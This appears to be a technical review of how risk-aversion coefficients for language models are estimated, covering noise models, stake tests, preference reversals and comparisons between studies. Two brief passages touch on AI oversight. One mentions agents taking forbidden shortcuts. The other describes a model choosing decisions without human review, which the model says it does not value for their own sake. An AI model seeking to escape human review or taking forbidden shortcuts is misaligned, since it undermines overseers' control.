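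Estimates of κ, which measures how responsive a model's choices are to differences in utility, can vary widely. Utility here is measured in percentage points of expected return, minus a deduction for risk. One extra point moves Gemma 4 (31B), with a κ of 1.482, from an even split to choosing the better portfolio 81% of the time. The same increase moves Llama 3.1 (8B), with a κ of 0.039, only to 51%. These two values of κ differ by a factor of almost forty, while the estimates of risk aversion differ by a factor of nearly four across the twelve models. An analyst who assumed that all the models were equally noisy would mistake some of the difference in responsiveness for a difference in risk attitude.

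The result applies only to a single forced token sampled from the full distribution. Many providers offer a setting called top-p that lets users cut off unlikely tokens. If top-p is 0.9 and A has a probability of 93%, the system always returns A, and the choice curve looks steeper than the scores imply. Buchanan and Foster therefore set top-p to 1.

Temperature affects a model's choices differently when the model reasons in writing first. Suppose 70% of its reasoning texts end firmly in favour of the certain amount and 30% firmly in favour of the lottery. Each text already determines the letter that follows it, so halving the temperature for that letter alone leaves the split unchanged, whereas the softmax formula applied to the final choice would raise 70% to 84%. A lower temperature can change the split only by changing which reasoning the model writes. For such a model, a risk-aversion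 coefficient that varies from one answer to the next may describe the choices better than a fixed utility with added noise.

The identity also does not make the scores a utility of money, because it would hold equally for a model that chose by the length of the numbers. With open-weight models, researchers can test directly whether payoffs explain the scores. After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster's utility function explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the scores of their seven open-weight models. The remaining variation reflects something other than that function, because scores read directly from the network contain no sampling noise.

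### When more risk aversion predicts fewer safe choices

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; journal version 2018) shows that with additive noise, the predicted share of safe choices need not rise with the risk-aversion coefficient r. A good fit on one list can hide this flaw.

Row 5 of the Holt-Laury list illustrates the problem. At r = 2, the CRRA utility of x is −1/x. In dollars, the safe option has an expected utility of

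½ × (−1/2.00) + ½ × (−1/1.60) = −0.5625,

and the risky option has

½ × (−1/3.85) + ½ × (−1/0.10) = −5.130.

The difference in expected utility is 4.57. With a noise scale of 1, the model predicts the safe option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4.57)), or 99%. If the same payoffs are written in cents, as 200, 160, 385 and 10, every utility shrinks by a factor of 100 and the difference falls to 0.0457. The predicted probability is then 51%, even though the amounts of money and the risk aversion are the same.

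The table extends the calculation to other values of r, with the noise scale still at 1.

| r | Safe choices in row 5, payoffs in dollars | Safe choices in row 5, payoffs in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 90% |
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 55% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% |

In cents, the share peaks at about 99% near r = 0.4 and then falls towards 50%. When r is above 1, the utility function is nearly flat over large numbers, so the differences in utility between payoffs become tiny and noise determines the choices. In dollars, the share keeps rising because the lowest payoff is below 1, where the function becomes steeper as r grows.

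Apesteguia and Ballester show that one observed share of safe choices can fit two coefficients. With payoffs in cents, a 90% share in row 5 fits both r = 0.19 and r = 0.75. They also show that the estimate has a ceiling. A model that always took the safe option in row 5 would get an r of about 0.4 from that row, however cautious it was.

The problem also arises without contrived units. Their example offers $5 for certain against a gamble that pays $60 with probability 10% and $1 otherwise. A chooser with an r above 0.19 prefers the $5, but once r passes 0.75, the additive model predicts that greater risk aversion makes choosing the gamble more likely. Raising the payoffs brings this turning point closer to 0.19.

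#### A free noise scale and a shared one

If the analyst estimates μ from the same list as r, the choice of units does not affect the estimate of r. Multiplying every payoff by k multiplies every utility difference by k^(1−r), and μ can change by the same factor. In the example with r = 2, a noise scale of 0.01 in cents gives the same 99% as a noise scale of 1 in dollars. *REDRUM* (Conte and Hey, 2026) confirms for random-utility models in general that when every task has the same change of scale, the estimated noise absorbs it and the likelihood of r is unchanged.

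Sharing one noise parameter μ across lists with different stakes can bias the estimate of r. Suppose a model produces the same orderly choice curve on the original Holt-Laury list and on a version with every payoff multiplied by ten. Each list gives r = 0.15. But at that value, utility differences are about seven times as large on the high-stakes list, so an additive-noise model with one μ predicts a much steeper curve there. The predicted curves are equally steep only at r = 1. Maximum likelihood compromises between matching the crossing point and matching the steepness, and returns an r of about 0.3, which neither list gives on its own. Fitting a separate μ for each list brings the estimate back to 0.15.

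This could easily happen with a language model that compares payoffs in relative terms, because its curve would have the same shape at every scale. Conte and Hey find that a common error scale may distort estimates when tasks have different effective scales, and that letting the noise vary in a simple way between groups of tasks makes estimation stable again. Comparisons between models likewise need a separate μ for each model.

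### Reversals that survive flexible noise

Separate noise scales protect the estimate of r, but not every prediction made from it. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) compares two choosers, Anne, with an r of 0.8, and Bob, with an r of 0.3. Anne's choices are also less noisy. The table shows how often each would take the safe amount over a coin flip with the same average payoff, first at the original stakes and then with every payoff tripled.

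| Safe amount and coin flip | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4 and $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10, or $4 and $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14, or $6 and $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne is more cautious than Bob at the original stakes, but the fitted models predict that she will be less cautious than him when the stakes triple. This is again due to the factor k^(1−r). Tripling the payoffs multiplies Bob's utility differences by 3^0.7, or 2.16, and Anne's by 3^0.2, or 1.25, while the noise stays the same. Bob's preference for the safe amount is weaker than Anne's at the original stakes, but it grows much faster as the stakes rise.

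Sung and Wincelberg prove that more flexible noise cannot remove such reversals under CRRA, although earlier researchers had hoped it would. Reversals occur somewhere even if each chooser has a different noise distribution and the amount of noise varies continuously from menu to menu. They also occur if the noise applies to certainty equivalents instead of utilities. The proof does not cover discontinuous forms of noise, such as a constant error rate (a "tremble"). With a tremble, a more risk-averse chooser who also errs less takes the safer option more often at every scale.

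The reversals do not contradict Conte and Hey, whose result concerns the recovery of r from a given set of tasks. The 50% crossing also still marks indifference, because in all these choice models a chooser takes the preferred option more than half the time. But the reversals make it unreliable to infer how often two language models will choose the safe option at one stake from their coefficients at another. An evaluator who needs those frequencies should measure them at the new stake.

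### Four proposed cures

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend the random-coefficient model, in which a higher centre r always raises the share of safe choices because more of the draws exceed the cutoff. For 253 people in a Danish experiment, the average r was 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with the random-coefficient model. The gap was wider for the most risk-averse subjects, at 1.46 and 1.87, as one would expect if additive noise imposes a ceiling. Sung and Wincelberg object that the random-coefficient model allows no errors where every plausible coefficient favours the same option, which is why it needs a tremble in dominance rows.

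Another cure, contextual utility, divides the utility difference in each row by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst payoffs in that row. For the coin flip between 20 tokens and nothing, the predicted share becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp{−[(c/20)^(1−r) − ½]/μ}).

Only the ratio c/20 appears, so the units cancel, and for any r below 1 the predicted share of certain choices rises with r. Contextual utility therefore suits a certainty-equivalent list, where each row contains three different amounts. A Holt-Laury row contains four, and Apesteguia and Ballester show that with more than three outcomes, the predicted share of safer choices under contextual utility does not always rise with r.

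Sung and Wincelberg prefer to give up CRRA. One family they propose, sum-power utility, mixes two fixed CRRA functions, and the parameter to estimate is the weight on the more risk-averse one. For example, if the mixture combines linear utility (r = 0) and logarithmic utility (r = 1), a model that is evenly split in row 6 of the Holt-Laury list has a weight of 0.42 on the logarithm. A pure CRRA function gives r = 0.41 for the same split. The family allows noise specifications without reversals, but the weight depends on the unit of account. In this example, it rises to 0.99 if the payoffs are in cents instead of dollars. A study that uses such a family has to fix the unit in advance and report it.

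Buchanan and Foster also avoid CRRA, partly because of Apesteguia and Ballester's result. They value a portfolio at its expected return minus β times the average squared return, and estimate β. The difference in value between two portfolios is then linear in β, so the predicted share always moves in one direction as β rises. Their coefficient is on a different scale from r, so readers can't look it up in the Holt-Laury table.

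### A position on the list instead of a coefficient

Mikaelson and colleagues fit no utility function at all. They report the normalized switching position,

u = (c* − L) / (H − L),

where L and H are the lottery's lowest and highest payoffs and 0.5 is risk neutral. Claude Opus 5's 9.10 tokens out of 20 give a u of 0.455.

They abandoned CRRA for three reasons. First, they wanted to compare the token lottery with realistic scenarios, where plausible payoffs require different stakes. Second, the relative spread of those payoffs varies by a factor of six. Third, they found no support in earlier studies for a single stable utility function across language models, and without one a fitted r would not carry over between scenarios.

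The varying spread also rules out simpler measures. The plain risk premium, expected value minus certainty equivalent, depends on the unit of payoff. Dividing it by the expected value removes the units, but the result can't exceed 15% for a gamble whose payoffs lie within 15% of their expected value, while it can reach 100% for the token lottery. A third measure divides the premium by the variance and is a good approximation only for small risks.

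Dividing the premium by the standard deviation σ avoids these problems, and for a lottery with two equally likely payoffs this is what u does. The standard deviation is half the distance from L to H, so

u = ½ − (expected value − c*) / (2σ).

For Claude Opus 5, the premium is 0.9 tokens and σ is 10, which gives 0.5 − 0.9/20 = 0.455. The equation is exact at any spread. Within this family of even-odds lotteries, the average and standard deviation completely describe a lottery for anyone who maximises expected utility, which is a classical result in decision theory.

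Values of u can be compared as measurements, but they need not reflect a stable preference, because the same u implies different risk-aversion coefficients (r) on different lotteries. A u of 0.455 corresponds to an r of 0.12 on the token lottery and about 0.34 on the narrower dollar gambles described earlier. A model with a true r of 0.5 everywhere would have a u of 0.25 on the token lottery and 0.43 on the dollar gambles. The shape of the gamble alone can therefore change u between two scenarios. To account for this, Mikaelson and colleagues compare the u in each scenario with the u that their anchor study predicts from that scenario's numbers.

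Their appendix also defines L and H in one passage as the ends of the list of certain amounts, but treats them in another as the lottery's payoffs. The two are the same when the list spans the lottery's whole range, but a token list from 5 to 15 covers only part of it. If L and H were the list's ends, Claude Opus 5's u would be 0.41 instead of 0.455, and the equation with σ would not hold.

The measure u works only for even odds. If a lottery pays 20 tokens with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 2 tokens and risk neutrality lies at u = 0.1. A risk-averse model's u can then be at most 0.1 below neutrality, while a risk-seeking model's can be up to 0.9 above it. u is undefined for the Holt-Laury list, where the probability changes in every row and neither option is certain. Because u is a rescaled certainty equivalent, it also depends on the assumptions of the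 logistic fit, including that the curve crosses 50% exactly once.

### Choosing an estimator for a study

For a single list, the best starting point is the 50% crossing with its profile-likelihood interval, because it uses every answer and the fit doesn't depend on a utility function. The analyst can then convert the estimate and both ends of the interval to risk-aversion coefficients. The study should also report the steepness of the curve and the temperature, since readers need both to work out how noisy the choices were.

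A likelihood that assumes CRRA utility is worth the extra assumptions when a study combines several lists to estimate one r. The analyst should first fit each list separately, then give each its own noise scale in the combined fit, and add a tremble term if the dominance rows contain errors. If the separate estimates of r differ by more than their uncertainty intervals can explain, the combined r does not describe any of the lists.

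## Testing whether the coefficient holds for other stakes and tasks

A coefficient r estimated from a single price list describes only the model's choices on that list. To describe the model itself, r must stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, as the CRRA formula implies. It must also match the r estimated from a different task, within the margins of error, and predict choices that the analyst did not use to estimate it.

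### Larger stakes make people more cautious

Holt and Laury ran their ten-row task at the original payoffs and at 20, 50 and 90 times those payoffs. The table shows the average number of safe choices when they paid in cash. The values in the last column are rough because they are interpolated between the midpoints of the intervals in the conversion table.

| Payoffs multiplied by | Largest payoff | Average safe choices | Approximate r |
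|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.85 | 5.2 | 0.33 |
| 20 | $77.00 | 6.0 | 0.55 |
| 50 | $192.50 | 6.8 | 0.77 |
| 90 | $346.50 | 7.2 | 0.89 |

With hypothetical payoffs, the average stayed near five at every scale.

CRRA therefore fails for people at stakes below $350. Holt and Laury replaced it with a function that has a second parameter, a:

u(x) = [1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r))] / a.

The expo-power function's relative risk aversion is r + a(1−r)x^(1−r), which rises with the payoff. Holt and Laury estimated r at 0.269 and a at 0.029, which gives a relative risk aversion of 0.30 at $2 and 1.8 at $346.50. The function fits their data well, but it can't be extrapolated far beyond those payoffs. At $10 million it gives a relative risk aversion of about 2,800, and a person that risk averse would take almost any certain amount over a gamble.

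### Language models from $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues tested a far wider range of stakes. The expected value of their dollar gambles runs from $10 to $10 million, and the two payoffs are always half and one and a half times that value. Under CRRA, a chooser should therefore give up the same percentage of the expected value at every stake. If c is the certainty equivalent as a fraction of the expected value, r solves

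c^(1−r) = ½ × 0.5^(1−r) + ½ × 1.5^(1−r).

Four of the models gave up a larger percentage as the stakes rose. The premiums in the table are approximate, and the coefficients come from the equation above.

| Model | Premium at $10 | r | Premium at $10 million | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.74 | 24% | 1.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 0.37 | 15% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 0.37 | 15% | 1.12 |
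| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.60 |

Claude Sonnet 5 goes from "very risk averse" to "stay in bed" in Holt and Laury's classification when the stakes rise from $10 to millions of dollars. An evaluator who measured its risk aversion at $10 and assumed CRRA would expect it to choose a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million over any certain amount below $9 million. It actually accepts about $7.6 million instead of the flip.

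Two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, showed no trend, with premiums within 4% of zero at every stake. On this gamble, that range corresponds to an r between about -0.3 and 0.3, so the models could still fall into any of three of Holt and Laury's categories.

The prompt stated the expected value of each gamble, so the rising premiums can't be arithmetic errors. The flat results are harder to interpret. A model that only compares the certain amount with the printed expected value will have a premium near zero at any stake, but it might behave differently if it had to calculate the expected value itself.

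The anchor study in the same paper suggests that the wording matters. On its bare gambles, with expected values from 4 to 200, the newest Claude Sonnet, GPT and Gemini models changed little and stayed close to risk neutral, while Llama 4 became more cautious as stakes and spread increased. Llama 4's normalized switching position (u) varied by 0.108 across the grid, whereas a 4% premium in the dollar experiment moves u by only 0.04. Llama 4 therefore responded to the numbers only in the anchor study, and Claude Sonnet 5 only in the dollar experiment. The narrower range of stakes in the anchor study could explain why Claude Sonnet 5 showed no trend there, but not why it was already paying a 10% premium on a $10 gamble in the dollar experiment.

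Mikaelson and colleagues offer two explanations for the rising premiums. The models may reproduce the human pattern in their training data, or safety training may have taught them to be more cautious when the consequences are larger. The first explanation requires the models to reproduce how people choose when the money is real, because people's choices barely changed when the large payoffs were hypothetical, as they are for a model. The models' coefficients also rise more slowly than people's. Holt and Laury's averages imply that r increases by about 0.3 for each tenfold increase in stakes, compared with about 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

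#### A stable preference can also fail the stake test

The test assumes that utility depends on the payoff alone. Economists often apply CRRA to total wealth instead, so the chooser evaluates u(W + x), where W is what they already own. The chooser is then nearly risk-neutral over small gambles, and the risk premium grows as the payoffs become large relative to W.

Suppose a person owns $100,000 and has r = 1. For a coin flip between $5 and $15, the premium is practically zero. For a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million, it is

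10 − [√(5.1 × 15.1) − 0.1] = 1.32 million dollars,

or 13% of the expected value. This person's preference never changed, but an analyst who left out the $100,000 would report an r that rises with the stakes.

This could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 0% to 8%, but at most part of Claude Sonnet 5's rise. A chooser with an r of 1.9 would pay a 10% premium on the smallest gamble only if W were about $14. Almost all of the increase would then occur below $1,000, but Mikaelson and colleagues describe a progressive rise up to $10 million.

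An experimenter can separate the two readings by stating the beneficiary's wealth in the prompt, then multiplying only the payoffs by 100 in one run and both the payoffs and the wealth by 100 in another. CRRA over total wealth allows the premium to change in the first run but not in the second. If it rises in the second run as well, neither version of CRRA describes the model. In a third run, the experimenter can write the same payoffs in cents to check whether the model responds to the amount of money or to the number of digits.

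### The case for a stable attitude across tasks

The best evidence that models have a general attitude to risk comes from Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, who gave 50 models five tasks and repeated each one 100 times:

- a direct question asking whether the model is risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving;
- a rating of its willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10;
- the Gneezy-Potters task, in which the model has $10 and decides how much to bet on an asset that loses the bet with probability 67% and otherwise pays a gain of 2.5 times the bet;
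- the Eckel-Grossman task, a choice among six coin flips with increasing spread;
- a realistic investment scenario.

The paper reports that each model's risk persona was "remarkably stable" across the tasks. The models differed greatly, even within one developer's family. Some bet their whole endowment and others bet nothing.

In a second stage, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo and versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral) on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour, then repeated four of the tasks. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The shift persisted when they prompted the model to be more risk loving. These results are better evidence for an underlying disposition than a correlation between tasks, because one intervention changed the answers to several tasks. But the disposition might only be to sound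 careful, which could affect both self-ratings and investment decisions without changing how the model values money.

The five tasks also used different stakes, with endowments of $10, $100 and $1,000 in the Gneezy-Potters task. Stable answers over this range are compatible with the trend Mikaelson and colleagues found. If Claude Sonnet 5's premium rises evenly with each tenfold increase in stakes, a hundredfold increase adds less than five percentage points, which a coarse task could miss.

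#### Similar caution is not the same coefficient

Models can be consistent in the sense that a cautious one is cautious everywhere, and still fail to produce the same r twice. Two of the five tasks convert directly into CRRA coefficients, so they show what strict agreement would require. In the Gneezy-Potters task, the chooser picks the bet b that maximises

0.67 × u(10 − b) + 0.33 × u(10 + 2.5b).

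At the best bet, the gain from wagering slightly more equals the loss, which gives

(10 + 2.5b) / (10 − b) = (0.825/0.67)^(1/r).

The table matches each Eckel-Grossman option with the bets that the same r implies.

| Eckel-Grossman option (each payoff 50%) | r | Bet out of $10 with the same r |
|---|---|---|
| A: 28 or 28 | above 3.46 | less than $0.17 |
| B: 24 or 36 | 1.16 to 3.46 | $0.17 to $0.53 |
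| C: 20 or 44 | 0.71 to 1.16 | $0.53 to $0.89 |
| D: 16 or 52 | 0.50 to 0.71 | $0.89 to $1.29 |
| E: 12 or 60 | 0 to 0.50 | $1.29 to $10 |
| F: 2 or 70 | below 0 | $10 |

Picking option C implies an r of at least 0.71, while betting $5 implies an r of 0.14, even though a model that does both looks moderately cautious in each task. A correlation across 50 models would not reveal this discrepancy if it were similar in every model. Ouyang and colleagues' result therefore supports describing one model as more cautious than another, but using a coefficient from one task in another requires the stricter test of calculating r and its interval separately for each task.

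### Choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher

Under any utility function, each gamble has a certainty equivalent, and the chooser should pick the gamble with the higher one. Choices and prices must therefore rank two gambles in the same order, whatever the value of r.

Take an 80% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of $16, both with an expected value of $3.20. Under CRRA, their certainty equivalents are

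4 × 0.8^(1/(1−r)) and 16 × 0.2^(1/(1−r)).

An 80% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of $16 have the same certainty equivalent, $3.20, at r = 0. At r = 0.25, their certainty equivalents are $2.97 and $1.87. If a model chooses the 80% gamble but asks a higher price for the 20% gamble, its choice implies a positive r and its prices imply a negative one.

A preregistered experiment found that recent models often do both. It covered Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, with 28 pairs of gambles. One prompt asked which gamble the model preferred, and separate prompts, each in a fresh context, asked for a selling price for each gamble. If a model chooses the safer gamble with probability p and prices it higher with probability q, its choices and prices disagree at a rate of

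p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| All disagreements | 48.4% | 30.7% |

If the models answered at random, their choices and prices would disagree half the time, so noise could explain the total number of disagreements. It could not explain the uneven split between the two directions, because random answers would make both equally common. Even if the choices and prices were paired in the most favourable way, at least 34.2% of pairs would disagree at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. The models made few such errors when one gamble was better in every respect. The results are preliminary, but both display orders were equally common and almost no answers were unusable, which guards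 against the obvious artefacts.

A likely cause is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Psychologists proposed this explanation for people, who have shown the same reversal in experiments since the 1970s. For a price list, this means a direct question about a long shot's value can give a lower r than a series of choices would. The even-odds gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues can't reveal the problem, because they all have the same chance of winning.

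### New gambles, new wording and a third option

Buchanan and Foster estimated β, their measure of risk aversion, first with different portfolio menus but the same wording, then with different wording but the same menus. The "compact table" prompt removed most of the conversational text, and the "neutral" prompt used synonyms such as "select" for "choose". The figures are β multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Baseline | Other menus | Compact table | Neutral wording |
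|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 11.4 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 9.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 7.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Changing the menus changed the coefficient β by at most 12%, but changing the wording changed it by a factor of 60 for Llama 3.1 (8B). That model went from the second most risk averse of the seven to the least, and then to the most with the neutral wording. Gemma 4's β stayed within about 12% throughout. A study that varies only the gambles can therefore report a stable coefficient that changes when the question is reworded.

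The estimation method probably does not cause the instability. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a β of 4.5 (on the table's scale) and then estimated β from menus that were not in the training data. They recovered 4.56, and when the target was 0.1, they recovered 0.087. If a model has a definite coefficient, the method recovers it, at least with the wording used in training.

Adding an irrelevant option is another way to change the task. Under the utility model behind these estimates, the odds of choosing portfolio A over portfolio B should not change when a third portfolio, worse than both, joins the menu. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster score it as

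2 / (1 + exp|D|),

where D is the change in the log-odds of A over B. A score of 1 means no change. The twelve models scored between 0.12, for Gemma 4, and 0.92, for Llama 3.1 (8B).

If Gemma 4's log-odds changed by the same amount on every menu, its score would correspond to a change of about 2.7, enough to raise the probability of choosing one portfolio from 50% to 94%. But the score exaggerates the economic difference between the models because Gemma 4 responds much more sharply to any difference in value. When each model's shift is divided by its weight on expected return, it is equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and about 4 for Llama 3.1 (8B), the model with the best score.

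This failure does not distort a price list, because each row has only two options, but it limits what the list can predict about choices among more options, such as an agent's choice among several suppliers or investments. The Eckel-Grossman task also offers more than two options, so the number of options could account for part of any disagreement between that task and a price list.

### When no utility function fits

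It makes sense to ask whether r carries over to another task only if some utility function describes the choices in the first one. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, recorded which lottery each of six models chose from randomly generated pairs. They fitted a wide range of utility functions to these choices, including linear, quadratic and CRRA utility, prospect theory (which treats gains and losses differently), and Epstein-Zin utility, which evaluates a gamble's outcomes together instead of assigning each a separate utility. They then used the best function to predict choices they had left out of the fitting.

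| Model | Training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Text prediction only | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Text prediction only | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) Instruct | Following instructions | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) Instruct | Following instructions | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math (7B) | Mathematics | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | Reasoning | 60% |

Wang, Li and Chen conclude that models trained to follow instructions behave much as a utility function predicts, while some of the other classes of model do not. CRRA fit best only for the two general Qwen models. Many of the best-fitting functions were not concave (they did not flatten steadily as the payoff grew), so a positive r would not summarise them well.

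A model may score low because it follows a rule that none of the functions can express or because it answers almost at random, and the accuracy figures do not show which. If a model chooses the same lottery in 60% of calls on every question, no function can predict more than 60% of its answers. Asking each question 50 times would distinguish the two causes. The average share of the more common answer is the highest accuracy that any theory could reach, and the difference between that and the fitted function's score measures how poorly the function fits.

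A good fit does not show that the coefficient will carry over, either. Llama 3.1 (8B) Instruct was the most predictable of the six models here, but its β changed by a factor of 60 in Buchanan and Foster's wording test.

Wang, Li and Chen also had the six models answer 13 questions that financial planners use to assess clients' risk tolerance. All six fell in the "average" category, but fitting their lottery choices required functions of different shapes. Models in the same broad category can therefore behave quite differently on specific gambles.

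### How comparable the studies are

These results contradict one another less directly than their conclusions suggest, because the studies tested different models and asked for different kinds of answers.

| Study | Models | What they decided | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 50, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o | Self-ratings, bets and portfolio choices | Answer only |
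| Wang, Li and Chen | Six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Random pairs of lotteries | One of two options |
| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve, from Gemma 2 and GPT-4o to Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Portfolios described by return and risk | One letter, without reasoning |
| Preregistered experiment | Four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Pairs of gambles paying up to $33 | Choices and selling prices, with little or much reasoning |
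| Mikaelson and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | Even-odds gambles and realistic scenarios | One of two options |

Ouyang and colleagues check whether a model shows the same general tendency across tasks, while the other studies look for exact consistency, so both findings can hold for the same model. Results from older models also don't establish how newer ones behave. Mikaelson and colleagues tested 21 conditions, and the context shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of them, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. It shifted the choices of these models' successors in at most one condition, the pension fund decision.

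This is the best agreement across tasks in any of the studies, and it comes from models whose measured attitude is close to risk neutral almost everywhere. Every gamble also has even odds, which narrows the range of tasks. The agreement doesn't show whether such a model has a preference or is following a procedure.

Claude Opus 5 is the exception among the newest models, because it was more cautious in nine of the thirteen realistic scenarios than it was with the bare numbers. In one reply, it chose a guarantee of 14 decisions in every 100 without human review over a coin flip between 80 and 10. Read as risk aversion, that choice implies an r of at least 3, compared with 0.12 for the same model on the token list. But the model wrote that it does not value independent decisions for their own sake. If more autonomy is not better for the model, the choice doesn't measure risk aversion and shouldn't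 be converted into r. Comparing r across tasks requires payoffs where more is better for the chooser in every task.

### Predicting choices outside the list

Mikaelson and colleagues had four models choose between certain amounts and a coin flip with an expected value of 10, once in dollars ($5 or $15) and once in tokens (0 or 20). To test whether r predicts choices in another gamble, an analyst can estimate it from the dollar gamble and calculate where the model should switch on the token list. The analyst can also predict the switch from the normalized switching position, u, assuming it stays the same across the two gambles.

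| Model | r from dollars | Tokens predicted by r | Tokens predicted by u | Tokens measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.37 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.37 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.50 |

The coefficient predicts choices accurately only for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose half-token gap is no larger than the effect of taking the certain amount at a tie. The prediction is badly wrong for Claude Sonnet 5, which took the lottery in half of the eleven rows, although a chooser with that r would take the certain amount in all of them. The errors are large partly because CRRA utility falls steeply near zero, so even a moderate r implies a strong aversion to a gamble that may pay nothing. Predictions from the switching position are within about half a token for every model except Claude Sonnet 5.

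The two prompts also differed in wording, since only the dollar prompt gave the expected value, asked for written reasoning and mentioned other certain amounts. The comparison therefore tests whether r holds when the task and the wording change together, as they usually do in practice. To test the utility function alone, the experimenter should put both gambles in the same prompt.

Predicting behaviour in a different kind of situation is harder still. In October 2026, Abels and co-authors reported that preferences elicited from language models did not consistently predict how the models played in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. They had measured social and environmental preferences, not attitudes to risk, so the result is a reason for caution about elicited preferences in general but not direct evidence against r.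 Mikaelson and colleagues have not yet tested whether their risk profiles predict what an agent does, such as whether it takes a forbidden shortcut to finish a task, and they say there is no guarantee that the profiles will.

### Do people pass these tests?

A model that fails all three tests may only be doing what people do. Holt and Laury's subjects failed the stake test, and people's answers differed between the methods Csermely and Rabas compared.

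Goeree and García-Pola tested whether the Holt-Laury task measures the curvature of utility at all. Their second task checked whether each additional dollar added less utility than the one before, without assuming CRRA or any other formula. If the number of safe choices in the Holt-Laury task reflects this curvature, people who make more safe choices should show more of it in the second task. The two measures were uncorrelated across the 72 subjects, so the Holt-Laury coefficient did not predict the curvature it is supposed to describe.

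People's coefficients therefore do not hold across stakes and tasks either. In some respects the newest models are more regular than people, since few people would answer twenty different scenarios in the same way. The smaller models' sensitivity to wording looks worse than anything in the human experiments described here, though Andersen and colleagues also found that the format of the table changed people's measured attitudes.

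The comparison with people is less reassuring for someone who plans to use the coefficient, because a person's r is mostly used in averages over many people, where individual errors partly cancel. A model's r is used to predict one system that may make the same kind of decision for thousands of users. Buchanan and Foster point out that a model's risk attitude affects more than the individual user when many such decisions meet in the same market. If Claude Sonnet 5 is more cautious at $10 million than its $10 coefficient implies, the prediction is wrong in the same direction for every copy, so averaging across copies does not remove the error.

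## Telling a risk preference from an expected-value calculation

A model can complete a price list by calculating each option's expected value and choosing the higher one. On the token list, it only has to compare the certain amount with 10, however the options are worded or ordered. This produces a single switch and an r near zero, or 0.07 if it chooses the certain amount in a tie.

A model that chooses the option with the higher expected value in every row may have a risk-neutral preference, meaning that it values every extra token equally and is indifferent to how widely the payoffs are spread. Or it may be treating each row as an arithmetic exercise in finding the larger number, which involves no attitude to risk.

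A model can calculate expected values and still have a risk preference. An insurer with thousands of similar policies calculates expected values because it cares about the average payout. But it would stop relying on the average if a single policy could bankrupt it, whereas a model that only compares the printed numbers would still choose the option with the higher expected value.

### Why consistency does not settle the question

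A calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, and so does a settled preference. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models have become more stable because they increasingly choose by expected value. But in one of their own tests, they found stable choices that did not follow expected value at all.

The test compared two kinds of scenario in which models were cautious. In one, a low payoff triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. In the other, it only meant less of something, such as revenue or trips. The models were equally far from expected value in both. But changing the prompt moved the normalized switching position (u) by only 0.01 to 0.06 in three scenarios with a stated consequence, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three without one.

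A model can be cautious and very stable when the scenario leaves it one defensible rule, such as never risking the bridge. When nothing comparable to losing a bridge was at stake, the models seemed to decide afresh each time whether to maximise the quantity or hold back. In some scenarios, including one on farm policy, most of the instability came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity. Stability suggests that a model is following a single rule, but it doesn't show which rule or why.

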